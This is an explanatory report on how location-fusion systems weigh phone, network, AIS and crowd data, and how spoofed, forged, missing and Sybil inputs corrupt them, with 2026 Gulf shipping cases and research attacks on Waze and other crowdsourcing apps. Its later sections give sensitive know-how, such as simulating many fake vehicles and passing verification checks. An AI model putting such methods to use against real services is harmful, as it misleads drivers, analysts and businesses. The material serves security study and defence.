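# False and degraded data in AI systems that combine phone, network and open-source signals

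## What these systems combine and how they weigh it

Fusion means combining several sources into one estimate, with more weight given to those believed to be more accurate. Engineers first developed it for instruments they owned and could calibrate, such as the radar and gyroscopes of a single aircraft. Many AI systems now apply it to data that other people produce. They estimate the location of a phone, ship or crowd from satellite navigation, Wi-Fi and cell measurements, location records bought from brokers, ship broadcasts, satellite images and messages from the public. This data includes commercial signals, which businesses collect for their own purposes and then sell, and crowd-sourced signals, which many people or their devices contribute, knowingly or not.

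The most familiar example is the smartphone, which merges satellite, Wi-Fi, cell and Bluetooth measurements into a single position on a map. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2025) describes how payment services such as Revolut and WeChat Pay compare that position with the place of a purchase and may decline the transaction if the two differ. The US Department of Defense wants a real-time picture of the battlefield for its commanders, and *From Secrets to Sensors*, a column in the security publication The Cipher Brief, argues for building it on public and commercial data. Such data can also help adversaries, who have used commercial location data to target US forces in war zones, according to *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026).

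### The sources

Most of the other sources depend on satellite navigation. A global navigation satellite system, or GNSS, is a set of satellites that broadcast the time and their own orbits. A receiver uses the arrival times of at least four signals to calculate its distances from the satellites, and from those its position. Governments run these systems (the American one is GPS, the European one Galileo) and provide the civilian signal free for navigation and timekeeping. According to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*, a phone under open sky is typically accurate to within 4.9 m, and is less accurate near buildings, bridges and trees. The government's accuracy commitment is a ranging error of at most 2 m for 95% of the time, and it covers only the signal in space, not the phone's position.

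Civilian GPS signals carry nothing that proves their origin, so they can be spoofed, meaning that a receiver accepts a counterfeit signal as real. Since July 2025, Galileo has offered a partial remedy, a digital signature on its navigation messages called OSNMA. The European Commission's *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (2025) states that no other provider offered open authentication to civilian users at that time. The signature shows that the message came from Galileo unaltered, but it does not authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute its distance to the satellite. Another service is being prepared to cover that. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that OSNMA also does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, which drowns a signal in noise. New trucks and buses in the EU have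 had to carry a tachograph with OSNMA since December 2025, but mass-market devices such as wearables and asset trackers have so far had little access to it.

Wi-Fi positioning exists because satellite reception drains a phone's battery and works badly indoors. Apple and Google each keep a database of Wi-Fi access points and their locations. Rye and Levin (2024) explain in *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems* that the public's phones supply the data. When a phone knows its position from GPS, it periodically reports its coordinates and the identifiers of nearby access points. Later, a phone without a GPS position sends in the identifiers it detects. Google's server returns a computed position, while Apple's returns the locations of those access points and up to 400 neighbours, from which the phone calculates its position. Neither company requires proof that the phone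 detects the access points it lists, and Apple's server will return locations on two different continents to a computer on a third. This openness can let outsiders use a phone company's internal database as an open source. Rye and Levin used it to collect the locations of over 2 billion identifiers in a year, follow devices into Ukraine and record the disappearance of devices in Gaza.

Cell positioning is coarser. Mobile operators record which antenna handled each call, text or data session for billing, and researchers reuse the records to study movement. *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science* (Pappalardo, Manley and colleagues, 2023) reports that one antenna in the countryside often covers 100 km² or more. A circle of 100 km² has a radius of 5.6 km, and the record does not show where in that area the phone was. There is less doubt about the origin of these records than about that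 of other data, because the network authenticates the SIM card, so each record belongs to a real subscription. A phone that works out its own position from nearby masts has weaker protection, because a rogue mast can mislead it.

The phone locations that brokers sell begin in a software development kit, a package of code that a developer builds into an app for analytics, advertising or location features. In *Your Signal, Their Data*, Girish, Reardon and colleagues (2025) examined 52 kits that scan for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth and found them in 9,976 Android apps, 86% of which collected at least one sensitive kind of data, such as GPS coordinates, scan results or the advertising identifier, which advertisers use to recognise a phone. Brokers then buy, collate and resell the records, sometimes through long chains of intermediaries (NDTV, *US Forces In War Zones Being Targeted Using Location Data*).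 Advertising pays for the trade, but Girish and colleagues cite press reports that the FBI and the US immigration agency ICE have also obtained such data. A typical record holds an advertising identifier, a pair of coordinates and a time. The phone does not sign the record, and a buyer at the end of the chain usually has only the seller's word for its provenance (where it came from and who has altered it).

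The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio so that other ships can avoid it and coastal authorities can monitor traffic. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires AIS on all passenger ships, on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, and on cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on domestic voyages. IMO's *AIS transponders* gives the end of 2004 as the deadline for fitting it. Warships are exempt. The position normally comes from a GPS receiver, often inside the AIS unit, so any error in the GPS position is broadcast as the ship's position. In December 2004, IMO's safety committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web, but it continued, and tracking sites and fusion systems now depend on the data.

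AIS does not authenticate messages. Kessler and Zorri's *AIS Spoofing* lists four protections that the protocol lacks: a check that the stated position is valid, a timestamp for when the message was sent, proof of who sent it, and a safeguard against alteration. Researchers at the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland demonstrated the consequence at sea in September 2024. They broadcast a virtual navigation mark, which exists only on ships' screens, and sent a digital signature for it on a separate channel. Then they broadcast an unsigned counterfeit that changed the north mark to a south mark. The test ship's display showed the counterfeit at once, while a trial receiver that could read signatures kept the genuine mark. *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) adds that no ship's standard equipment can yet read such signatures. Under rules that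 IMO expects to take effect on 1 January 2028, ships may use either AIS or VDES, a successor system designed to include authentication, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

Satellite images are valuable in fusion mainly because they do not depend on a ship's cooperation. Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they cannot see ships at night or through cloud. Radar satellites send out pulses and record the echoes, which works in both conditions, but a ship in a radar image is usually a bright spot without a name. Space agencies produce images for mapping and environmental monitoring, and companies produce them for sale. When false AIS tracks showed HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships heading for the Irish Sea, analysts at the monitoring groups Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth checked satellite images and found none of the ships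 there, as Kessler and Zorri recount. An image that comes straight from the satellite's operator has a short, known history, which a copy from social media may lack. An image shows one moment, and a ship at 12 knots covers 22 km in an hour, so a system has to project the ship's track forward or back to the moment of the image before comparing them.

People also serve as sensors, through social media posts and websites that gather reports of disease outbreaks. They write to warn, complain or talk to friends, and seldom for analysts. An account name shows at most that somebody has the password, not that they saw what the post describes. Every instrument has, at least on paper, a figure for the size of its errors, but the system's designer has to supply one for reports from people.

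### The weighting

Fusion needs that figure because it determines how much each source counts. The standard method is inverse-variance weighting. Take a phone on a straight street, with distances measured from one end. Satellite positioning has an error of 5 m and puts the phone at 0 m. Wi-Fi has an error of 20 m and puts it at 100 m. "Error" here means the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of a miss, and its square is the variance. Each source receives a weight of one divided by its variance:

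- satellite: 1/5² = 1/25
- Wi-Fi: 1/20² = 1/400

With weights of 16 to 1, the combined position is (16 × 0 + 1 × 100) / 17, or about 6 m.

The rule minimizes the variance of the combined position when the two errors are independent. If the satellite position has a share *a* of the total weight and Wi-Fi has the rest, that variance is 25*a*² + 400(1 − *a*)². It is smallest when *a* is 400/425, or 16/17, which is the share the rule gives. The combined error is then 4.85 m, slightly less than that of the satellite position alone.

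If the satellite position is false and the phone is really at 100 m, the combined answer is still 6 m, which is wrong by 94 m. The stated error is also still 4.85 m, because the formula for it uses only the errors stated in advance, not the readings. A plain weighted average does not check the gap between the two positions, which in this case is a strong sign that something is wrong. Ordinary measurement errors of these sizes would typically put the positions about 21 m apart (the square root of 25 + 400), and if the errors follow the usual bell curve, a gap of 100 m should occur less than once in half a million cases.

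A residual is the difference between what a source reported and what the combined estimate implies it should have reported. Simply discarding the source with the largest residual can make the estimate worse. In this example, the residual is 6 m for the false satellite position and 94 m for the genuine Wi-Fi position. Dividing each residual by the source's stated error gives 1.2 and 4.7, so the system would still discard the genuine position.

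Phones behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In controlled tests, Liu and Papadimitratos gave smartphones a false satellite position and did not tamper with the other sources. The network position differed from the false one, but the fused position that apps received was close to it.

### What the weighting assumes

The example works only if the stated errors are right. The figure of 5 m suits a phone under open sky, but among tall buildings a satellite position can be off by 50 m or more. With 50 m in place of 5 m, the weights become 1/2,500 and 1/400, so Wi-Fi counts for about six times as much as the satellite position, and the same two readings give an answer of 86 m instead of 6 m. Neither reading contains the error figure that causes this difference, and the system that receives a location often cannot tell which figure to use. Liu and Papadimitratos observed that Android and iOS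 phones gave no notice when they lost the satellites and fell back on network signals alone.

The sum of two variances above also assumes that the errors are independent. That assumption may not hold when both sources rely on GPS, as do Wi-Fi databases built from GPS positions and AIS positions taken from GPS receivers.

For data of uncertain origin, the most important assumption is that no opponent chooses the errors. Random errors fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel, but an opponent can push errors in one direction, and the weights determine how far this moves the combined answer. In the example, shifting the satellite position by 100 m moves the combined answer by 94 m, while the same shift in the Wi-Fi position moves it by 6 m. Forging the source rated most accurate therefore has the largest effect, and the weights don't account for how hard each source is to forge.

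Researchers who work on detection sometimes state these assumptions explicitly. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, assume that errors in honest satellite, Wi-Fi and cell positions follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that an attack on the satellite signal leaves the other sources untouched. They argue that the second assumption holds because the systems are separate in practice and network signals are often authenticated or encrypted. Their *Guardian* paper, from the same year, rejects that assumption. In it, they falsified satellite and Wi-Fi positions together, so that both pointed to the same wrong place, and concluded that defences which treat only the satellite signal as suspect cannot be effective. The earlier assumption may still be reasonable against an opponent with limited means, but sensor testing cannot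 confirm it because it is a judgement about the opponent.

A trained model has no explicit formula of this kind, but training leads it to similar weights. Suppose a model learns one fixed pair of weights from examples in which the true position is known. If all the satellite positions in the examples are genuine, the learned ratio is again 16 to 1. If one in a hundred is false by 100 m in either direction, the satellite's average squared error rises from 25 to about 125 and the ratio falls to 3.2 to 1. The model then puts the phone at 24 m, which is a poor estimate whichever source is right. A more flexible model can learn to give Wi-Fi more weight when the two readings are far apart, but only if its examples include such attacks and the true position is known in each.

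Pappalardo and colleagues point to the lack of ground truth for human movement, meaning independent knowledge of what really happened, and warn that biases in the data can carry through to any result drawn from them. Liu and Papadimitratos note that when a user with a spoofed position shares location data, the provider uses that position to build its network positioning database. With enough such reports, the Wi-Fi position, which was the only evidence against the false satellite position in the example, would begin to agree with it.

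## Kinds of corruption: degraded, mistaken, forged and missing data

Inverse-variance weighting allows for one kind of fault in a report: a random error whose size the designer already knows. Reports from ships and phones go wrong in other ways as well, and each needs a different response. To tell them apart, let *x* be the true value (say, a ship's position), *m* the value that the sender's own instrument produced, and *r* the value that reached the fusion system. Data can then be:

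- degraded: *r* equals *m*, and *m* scatters around *x*, but more widely than the stated error
- mistaken: *r* equals *m*, but something has moved *m* away from *x* without the sender's knowledge, so an honest sender is itself deceived
- forged: somebody made up *r*, so it does not depend on *m*, or the sender does not exist at all, in which case there is no *x* or *m* either
- missing: *x* exists but no *r* arrives, because the sender switched off or because something blocked the measurement or the message

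The definitions apply separately to each item in a message. For example, if a ship broadcasts its true position under another ship's name, only the identity is forged.

For ships, the size of an error often distinguishes degraded positions from mistaken or forged ones. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, studied AIS data that more than 367,000 vessels broadcast between November 2024 and February 2025. They put the error from disturbances in the upper atmosphere at tens of metres, even in severe geomagnetic storms, and the error from reflected signals at a few hundred metres at most. Spoofing can move a reported position by many kilometres. One of their tests therefore flags a position only if it lies more than 5 km from where the ship's earlier motion would have taken it. This test would miss a spoofer who shifts a ship's reported position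 by 2 km.

Data can be mistaken without an attacker. Two ships may use the same identification number because someone misconfigured a transmitter, and a relay station may resend an old message with a new timestamp. Either fault makes a ship's track show the same impossible jumps as spoofing. Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, removed such faults from about 966 million AIS messages sent in Korean coastal waters. They then looked for disturbances that several ships shared, and found 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 gaps in reporting consistent with jamming. In their view, AIS data alone cannot tie an anomaly on a single ship to interference with satellite navigation, because too many other faults look the same.

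### Authentic but false

A message is authentic if it came unaltered from the sender it names. It is true if its content matches the world (*r* is close to *x*). Neither property implies the other. AIS messages carry no authentication, yet in Raymaker and colleagues' data 98.5% of positions were within 5 km of the predicted place.

Data can also be authentic but false, which matters more for defence. If every ship signed its AIS messages, a ship whose GPS receiver had accepted a counterfeit satellite signal would put a valid signature on a false position. A crew could also get a valid signature on an invented position by feeding it into the ship's transmitter before the message was signed. Signatures would stop an outsider from inventing a ship or using another ship's identity, provided the authority issuing the keys checks that each ship exists. Preventing mistaken positions requires authenticating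 the satellite signal itself, and Galileo so far offers only part of what a receiver needs to do that.

### The Gulf in 2026

All four kinds can be hard to recognise, and the war in the Gulf produced examples of most of them within a few months. The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Analysts at the ship-tracking service Starboard Maritime Intelligence soon counted at least 1,000 civilian ships with navigation problems, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*.

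On 10 March, ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) appeared to be sailing in long straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the tracking platform MarineTraffic attributed the lines to satellite interference. The tracks conflicted with the ships' simultaneous movements and with the headings they reported. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, which spoofing does not affect, so it can contradict the course traced by false positions. These positions were mistaken data, because real ships with honest crews broadcast what their receivers had computed. They were unusually misleading because analysts were watching for ships entering the strait, and the false tracks looked like ships doing so. The data firm Kpler introduced extra filtering to remove false crossings and port calls.

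The May case was stranger but easier to recognise as false. About 120 vessels appeared in a circle in the desert, an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi. They reported speeds of nearly 50 knots but did not move, although a ship at that speed would cover 93 km in an hour. About a dozen more appeared near the land border between Oman and the UAE at over 100 knots. Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* attributes this to jamming, but jamming removes positions, and these ships had positions in the wrong place, which points to spoofing. The larger group would have passed Raymaker and colleagues' speed test, which flags only speeds above 60 knots, but failed their test for positions on land.

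The number and variety of ships involved make it implausible, though not impossible, that 120 crews agreed to lie. Raymaker and colleagues found clusters of disturbed ships around the world, and the median cluster contained ships from 30 flag states. The owners of those ships would all have had to falsify the ships' positions at the same time and in the same way.

The November case was a forgery. Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November, a loaded Iranian supertanker named Khat Shekan, which means "line breaker", appeared on MarineTraffic and some other platforms, apparently bound for China. By Monday its signals placed it beyond the US naval blockade, which would have been a first since Washington reimposed it in July. Some accounts on X had already presented the voyage as Iran's first attempt to break through. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026)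 lists most of the checks the ship failed. The satellite check comes from a MarineTraffic post that appears in Proto Thema's *Μυστήριο με το ιρανικό τάνκερ που δήθεν έσπασε τον αμερικανικό αποκλεισμό*.

| Check | Result | What else could produce this result |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ship number from the IMO | None | An incomplete entry by the crew |
| Radio identity number in the IMO database | No match | A mistyped number, or a ship not in service, since the database lists only ships in service |
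| Earlier voyages | None | A newly built ship |
| Records at Bloomberg, Starboard, Kpler, Vortexa and Equasis | None | A new ship, or one under a new name |
| Satellite image of the broadcast position | No matching ship | A real ship that interference had displaced |

No single row proves forgery. The satellite image, for instance, would look the same for one of the ships off Ras Al Khaimah. But an innocent explanation would need several of these accidents at once, and somebody would have to have built and loaded a ship about 330 m long without leaving a record. MarineTraffic concluded that the signal was false, and analysts told Bloomberg that the ship may not exist. It is still unclear who transmitted the signal. The analysts suspected Tehran. According to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran refutes attempt to break US Naval blockade*, Iran's state broadcaster denied that any convoy had set out and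 blamed a misreading of tracking data.

These checks are less likely to catch a ship that uses the identity of another real ship. In March, a tanker carried what was probably Iranian oil through Hormuz under the name and IMO number of the Jamal, a ship that had gone for scrap the year before, so the number had a record and a history. Tahir (2026), in *Zombie ship using fake ID to shuttle Iranian oil*, reports that the tracking firm Huax followed the tanker to an anchorage off Sohar in Oman. Huax inferred from its broadcast draught (how deep the ship sits in the water) that it had unloaded there between 21 and 23 March. But crews enter the draught by hand, so this inference relies on a figure from a crew that was already lying about the ship's name.

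### The Skipper

The tanker Skipper is a harder case, because its position was first mistaken and then forged on the same day. After the US Coast Guard boarded it off Venezuela on 10 December 2025, the monitoring group SkyTruth reviewed its broadcasts for the year. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* reports that on 5 July the ship's broadcast position jumped to an oil terminal near the Iranian town of Bidkhun and circled there from 16:34 to 17:07 UTC. SkyTruth attributes this to outside interference. A few hours later the ship began broadcasting a different false track, which led to the north-western Gulf, near Iraqi waters, and continued until 9 July. SkyTruth considers it very likely that the operators produced this second track deliberately.

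A radar satellite passed over at 02:39 on 6 July, less than ten hours after the interference ended, and recorded no ship at the broadcast position, although the Skipper is 333 m long. This proves that the position was false but not who falsified it, because the ship would also have been somewhere else if its receiver had been fed false signals.

Other evidence separates the two episodes. The first was short and put the ship in a place where interference had already put at least one other, which suggests a shared outside cause. Three weeks earlier, during the war between Israel and Iran, the tanker Front Tyne had appeared in Russian farmland in the morning and near Bidkhun in the afternoon, according to The Daily Star's *Oil tankers near Iran appear to be in rural Russia*.

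The second episode lasted for days, and the operators had reason to hide where the ship was. The tracking group TankerTrackers.com told SkyTruth that on 8 July the Skipper was at Kharg Island, Iran's oil terminal. According to Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela*, Kpler's analysts found that the ship had broadcast positions at Iraq's Basrah terminal, whose logs did not record it. A cargo from Basrah would have been legal. Once the ship had left for China, its broadcasts were accurate again. Interference from a transmitter on shore would be unlikely to start and stop in line with one ship's loading schedule.

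The operators apparently falsified the ship's location again later that year. From 27 October to 8 December, the Skipper's location data showed it drifting off Guyana. More than a dozen satellite images showed it around 550 miles away off Venezuela, and some appeared to show it loading crude, according to ABC News' *Satellite images suggest seized tanker 'deliberately' manipulated location data* (2025). The repetition strengthens the case that the July discrepancy was deliberate, since a second accident of the same kind, on another continent and again during a loading, is unlikely.

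Other ships show two further signs of intent. The first is that nearby ships are unaffected. When the sanctioned tanker Hyperion broadcast positions on land near Vladivostok, Raymaker and colleagues found nothing comparable on other ships in the same corridor. The second is that somebody seems to switch the false positions on and off. SkyTruth (2023) followed the tanker Tivy Gold, whose false track ran along the Bulgarian coast while the ship was some 400 miles away. On 25 March 2023 its broadcast position jumped to its real berth at the Russian port of Taman. Two days later, as the ship left, the position jumped back to the same false line. The track of another tanker in that investigation, the Ginza, also contained random leaps around Europe and the South Atlantic. SkyTruth did not count these as evidence of intent because GPS interference in the Black Sea could have caused them.

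Even after the Skipper's seizure, accounts differ on whether its position data for November and early December was forged or missing. SkyTruth reports that the ship broadcast false positions until 8 December, whereas Inside GNSS reports that it disappeared from public tracking feeds from 7 November to 10 December. Coverage may explain the difference, since one company's receivers may pick up a broadcast that another's miss. *Tracking the Shadow Fleet*, an analysis by Pole Star, which sells tracking data, adds that the ship transmitted nothing on 200 days between November 2024 and November 2025, in six separate periods.

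### Motives

Air defence probably caused the interference in March and May. Starboard's analysts told The Insider that coastal states, possibly including the UAE and Qatar as well as Iran, were disrupting satellite navigation, which can hinder weapons that rely on it. The inland cluster in May followed missile and drone attacks on the UAE, and a Starboard analyst told Rigzone that shipping had been "caught in the crossfire". Raymaker and colleagues suspect that air defence also caused earlier interference near Gaza, which made ships appear to be at an airport in Jordan in bursts that coincided with escalations in the fighting. The location supports this explanation, because a false position that no sailor would believe was probably not aimed at ships.

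When operators falsify their own position, it is usually to evade sanctions. Switching off AIS would be simpler, but Raymaker and colleagues point out that insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships treat long silences as a warning sign, and a tanker needs all three to trade. A false track keeps the record continuous, and it only has to fool distant regulators and commodity analysts, since anyone nearby can see the ship. The study found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their positions, depending on how strictly an anomaly was defined.

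Crews also hide to protect themselves. During the war, many switched off their transponders to make it harder for Iran to find them. By October 2026, Gulf oil producers were assembling a fleet of nearly 230 tankers, many of which sailed with AIS off for safety, according to MarineLink's *Gulf Oil Producers Build Tanker Fleet as Security Risks Mount Around Hormuz*. Marina Civil's *GNSS disruption causing navigational challenges in the Strait of Hormuz* describes others that left AIS on but entered misleading details, possibly to give an identity that would make an attack less likely.

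The Khat Shekan forgery probably had a political purpose. Analysts told Bloomberg that Tehran may have wanted to show that it could still make the oil trade harder to monitor. The forgery could do that by circulating for just a day or two, even if it failed inspection.

Analysts cannot infer motive from the kind of corruption, especially when data is missing. A tanker that stops broadcasting its position near Hormuz may be avoiding missiles, sanctions or both, and the gap in its track looks the same in each case. Sharma (2026), in *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, argues that what matters is why a ship went dark and whether its operator can later prove that the reason was security, not concealment. The operator needs evidence from outside the tracking data to prove this.

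### What the tracking firms could not establish

Ships that did not transmit their positions made it difficult even to count the traffic. Between the ceasefire of 8 April and early June, US forces used aircraft, ships and satellites to count nearly 1,000 commercial transits of the strait. A count based on transponder signals found just over 650, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Counts Far More Hormuz Ship Transits Than Commercial Tracking Data Shows* (2026). The gap was wider by late August. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the British office that collects incident reports from merchant ships, lists 204 transits from all its sources for the week to 28 August. Its breakdown of ships visible on AIS covers only 59 of these, or 29%, and UKMTO marked the ship's flag as false in nine of the 59.

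Missing data does more damage when the missing ships differ from the visible ones. Of the 59 visible transits, 37 (63%) used the northern route along the Iranian coast, and UKMTO took its AIS data to suggest that operators increasingly favoured that route. Another 145 transits were not visible, so the northern share of all 204 could be anywhere from 18% (37 transits), if all the unseen ships took the southern route along Oman, to 89% (182 transits), if they all went north. The AIS data cannot narrow this range. There is also reason to think that 63% is too high. US forces were guiding ships along the southern route, and 16 of the 18 projectile strikes that UKMTO counted since 6 July took place there, so ships on that route had more reason to switch off AIS.

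The organisations that publish such figures acknowledged the problem. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), a multinational body that advises shipping, warned in April that its transit figures covered only ships that were transmitting. On 6 October Kpler counted seven transits and the data provider LSEG eight, but The Maritime Executive's *Hormuz Transits Fall to Lowest Level in Two Months as Attacks Increase* cautions that dark transits made exact numbers hard to determine. The close agreement does not show that the counts were accurate, because neither firm could see a silent ship on AIS. In November the published counts differed widely. UKMTO's weekly total of 325 averages about 46 transits a day, while JMIC cited tracking that showed roughly from under ten to the low teens. UKMTO said that it could not independently verify all the movements that the US reported, according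 to Gulf News' *Hormuz shipping 'below normal, but not stalled'*.

Huax had no AIS signal showing where the false Jamal had started, and only presumed that it was an Iranian port. In October, the maritime intelligence firm Windward saw three sanctioned tankers and a fishing-support vessel behave oddly near undersea cables, and one of the tankers had no AIS signal for 86 hours. According to MarineLink, Windward judged that AIS data alone could not establish whether the ships had surveyed the cables or lowered any equipment.

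A gap can also occur because a receiver fails. SkyTruth located two of the Black Sea tankers partly because a shore antenna near the Kerch Strait had picked up their signals, which cannot normally travel 400 miles. When that antenna stopped working in late March 2023, SkyTruth lost its means of finding a third tanker.

### Why the kind decides the remedy

If data is only degraded, it is enough to correct the stated error, as with the phone among tall buildings.

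This does not work for mistaken data. Suppose spoofing shifts a ship's AIS position by 50 km, while a coastal radar locates the ship with an error of 100 m. The system detects a possible problem and raises the stated AIS error to 1 km. The weights are then 1/1² for AIS and 1/0.1² for radar, or 1 to 100, and the combined position is wrong by 50/101 km, about 500 m. That is five times the radar's own error, so ignoring AIS would have been better. Collecting more reports doesn't help either. Averaging 120 independent readings reduces random error by a factor of about 11, but if one transmitter has shifted the reported positions of 120 ships to the same spot in the desert, their average is still that spot. A better response is to set aside satellite positions throughout the affected area until the interference ends, and to keep data it does not affect, such as identities and compass headings.

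When data is forged, the system should place less trust in the sender rather than in all data from the area. After July, the Skipper's broadcasts deserved less trust wherever it went, including off Guyana, and so did its draught and destination, which came from the same crew. This was no reason to distrust broadcasts from nearby ships. When data is missing, there is nothing to reweight. The system can look for the ship with other sensors or report a range, as with the 18% to 89% above, but it should not assume that a lack of broadcasts means no ship is there.

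A wrong diagnosis can therefore harm honest shipping businesses. Marina Civil warns that interference can make ships appear to be at Iranian ports they never entered, and that false AIS data can set off sanctions alerts against owners, charterers and insurers. Treating forged positions as interference, on the other hand, helps evaders. An analyst who blamed all of the Skipper's false positions between 5 and 9 July on the interference of the first afternoon would have missed its visit to Kharg Island.

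## False participants: one operator posing as many devices

Analysts could search shipping registers for the Khat Shekan, a single invented ship, but no register lists the phones on a road. A traffic map estimates speeds from whatever phones report their positions, and it counts each phone as a separate source. Anyone who can make the server accept phones that do not exist can therefore add as many false sources as they like. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. A Sybil device is one of many fake devices that a single operator runs.

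### Why averaging does not help

Suppose ten drivers travel at 100 km/h and each phone's speed report has an error of 10 km/h. Averaging the ten reports cuts the error to 10/√10, or 3.2 km/h. Then one operator adds 90 invented phones that all report 10 km/h:

- average speed: (10 × 100 + 90 × 10) / 100 = 19 km/h
- stated error: 10/√100 = 1 km/h

The estimate is now wrong by 81 km/h, but its stated error has fallen by more than two thirds. In general, if *n* real devices are right and *k* invented ones are all wrong by *d*, the average is wrong by *dk*/(*n* + *k*), which approaches *d* as *k* grows. The invented devices' errors do not cancel because they have a common cause, as with the 120 ships in the desert.

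The median, the middle value of the ordered reports, tolerates more false reports. With nine invented phones against ten real ones, it is still the speed of a real car. With 11 invented phones, it is the 10 km/h they report. Both rules give every device equal weight, so their safety depends on how hard it is to invent a device.

The cost of faking participation can be close to zero. In *CAPP*, Handaja and Lagesse describe a 2018 case in which a user of a Japanese shopping app set up machines to check in at locations continuously. The nearly 2.7 million check-ins earned the user store credit worth about 5.4 million yen ($53,500), or two yen per check-in.

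Real phones can produce the same effect. In February 2020, Simon Weckert pulled 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps changed the empty street from green to red. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) rates the cost of this method as high and that of simulated phones as moderate. Weckert's phones really were moving slowly along the street, so their location data was accurate, but Google Maps wrongly treated each phone as if it were in a separate car.

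### The Waze experiments

Waze is a navigation app that had an estimated 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. It calculates traffic speeds from users' GPS positions and accepts their reports of accidents, road closures and police. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how far fake vehicles could distort Waze's map. They later extended the work in *Ghost Riders*. They used empty rural roads, usually in the small hours, and stopped a test if a real user came near.

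When no real Waze user was on a road, one slow simulated vehicle could make Waze show a traffic jam there. This worked on three roads in Texas and 18 elsewhere in the United States and Canada. Waze then rerouted drivers whenever it estimated that the detour would be faster.

On a road with real users, the invented vehicles had to outweigh them. The researchers varied the mix of slow and fast vehicles and inferred the rule that Waze was using:

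speed shown = (majority's speed × majority's number + average speed × minority's number) / total number

Waze showed a highway as congested at speeds below 40 mph. In a hypothetical example, real cars on a highway travel at 65 mph and invented ones at 10 mph.

| Real cars | Invented cars | Plain average | Waze's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 46.7 mph | 58.9 mph |
| 10 | 20 | 28.3 mph | 16.1 mph |

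The rule favours the majority, which is sensible when one car differs from the rest because it has stopped for petrol. But an attacker who can add fake cars at will benefits from the rule once the fake cars outnumber the real ones.

Waze's system for correcting false reports had the same weakness. A false accident stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row marked it as "not there", and an attacker could use other invented vehicles to vote to keep it. Google Maps also displayed false accidents from Waze after about two minutes, without further checks, though it did not display the false jams. A system that combined the two maps would have received one person's invented accident from both sources.

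Simulating a complete phone takes a lot of computing power, and a laptop could run only ten at once. The researchers instead wrote small programs that each posed as a vehicle by exchanging messages with Waze's server as the app would. One modest computer ran 1,000 of these simulated vehicles with 11% of its memory and 2% of its processor. In the largest test, all 1,000 simulated driving slowly along a Texas highway for an hour. A traffic jam appeared on Waze after five minutes and lasted until the test ended, although all the vehicles used the same internet address.

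The researchers began trying to reach Waze's team before they wrote up the work in November 2014. They had also found that fake vehicles could follow real drivers, and much of Waze's response concerned this privacy problem. By October 2015 the app reported positions only while the user was driving, which cut the location data sent to the server almost tenfold.

After press coverage in April 2016, Waze said that changes made in the previous 24 hours would prevent fake vehicles from affecting its system, according to PhoneArena. Wang and colleagues report that they decoded the app's new message format within a day and that their attack still worked. Waze and the researchers began to cooperate in May 2016. Waze removed identifiers that had let others track a driver across trips, and it required users to confirm a phone number by text message before they could see identifying details of nearby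 drivers. The researchers passed that check with a temporary number.

### Ten services in 2021

*Characterizing Improper Input Validation Vulnerabilities of Mobile Crowdsourcing Services* (Khan, Woszczyk and colleagues, 2021) examined ten popular apps for fitness, prices, transport, nearby places and safety. Eight accepted false inputs, many of them physically impossible. The researchers could not test the other two, Google Maps and GasBuddy, in the same way because their tools could not read those apps' encrypted traffic, so the study does not show that these two reject false inputs.

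The servers accepted about 7,400 forged requests sent to them directly and another 516 false inputs made through simulated location sensors or the apps' own screens. The fitness service Strava recorded a run of 50,000 km in three and a half hours, about 14,300 km/h. A toilet finder accepted entries for toilets in the middle of the ocean. The public transport app Transit accepted a false report of a passenger on a bus travelling at 2,350 km/h. In three of ten trials at that speed, the false bus changed what another user saw.

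Simple limits would stop such inputs. The researchers calculate that capping runs at 420 miles, 20% above the longest known non-stop run, would remove 98.65% of the distances that Strava accepted. For an app that maps police speed detectors, they generated 2,701 points across the globe, and requiring points to be within 10 m of a road would exclude all but three. These figures measure how much of the input range a limit removes, not how many attacks it would stop. A fake car reported as moving along a real highway at 15 mph would pass every such check.

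Checking whether posts made sense also failed to stop many fake ones. Neighbors, a neighbourhood safety app, rejected all 100 posts made of random words, but accepted 66 of 100 written by GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained on genuine posts. When they added a matching picture, the app accepted 80 of 100. Current language models write far better than GPT-2, so fluent, relevant text is even weaker evidence of a real witness.

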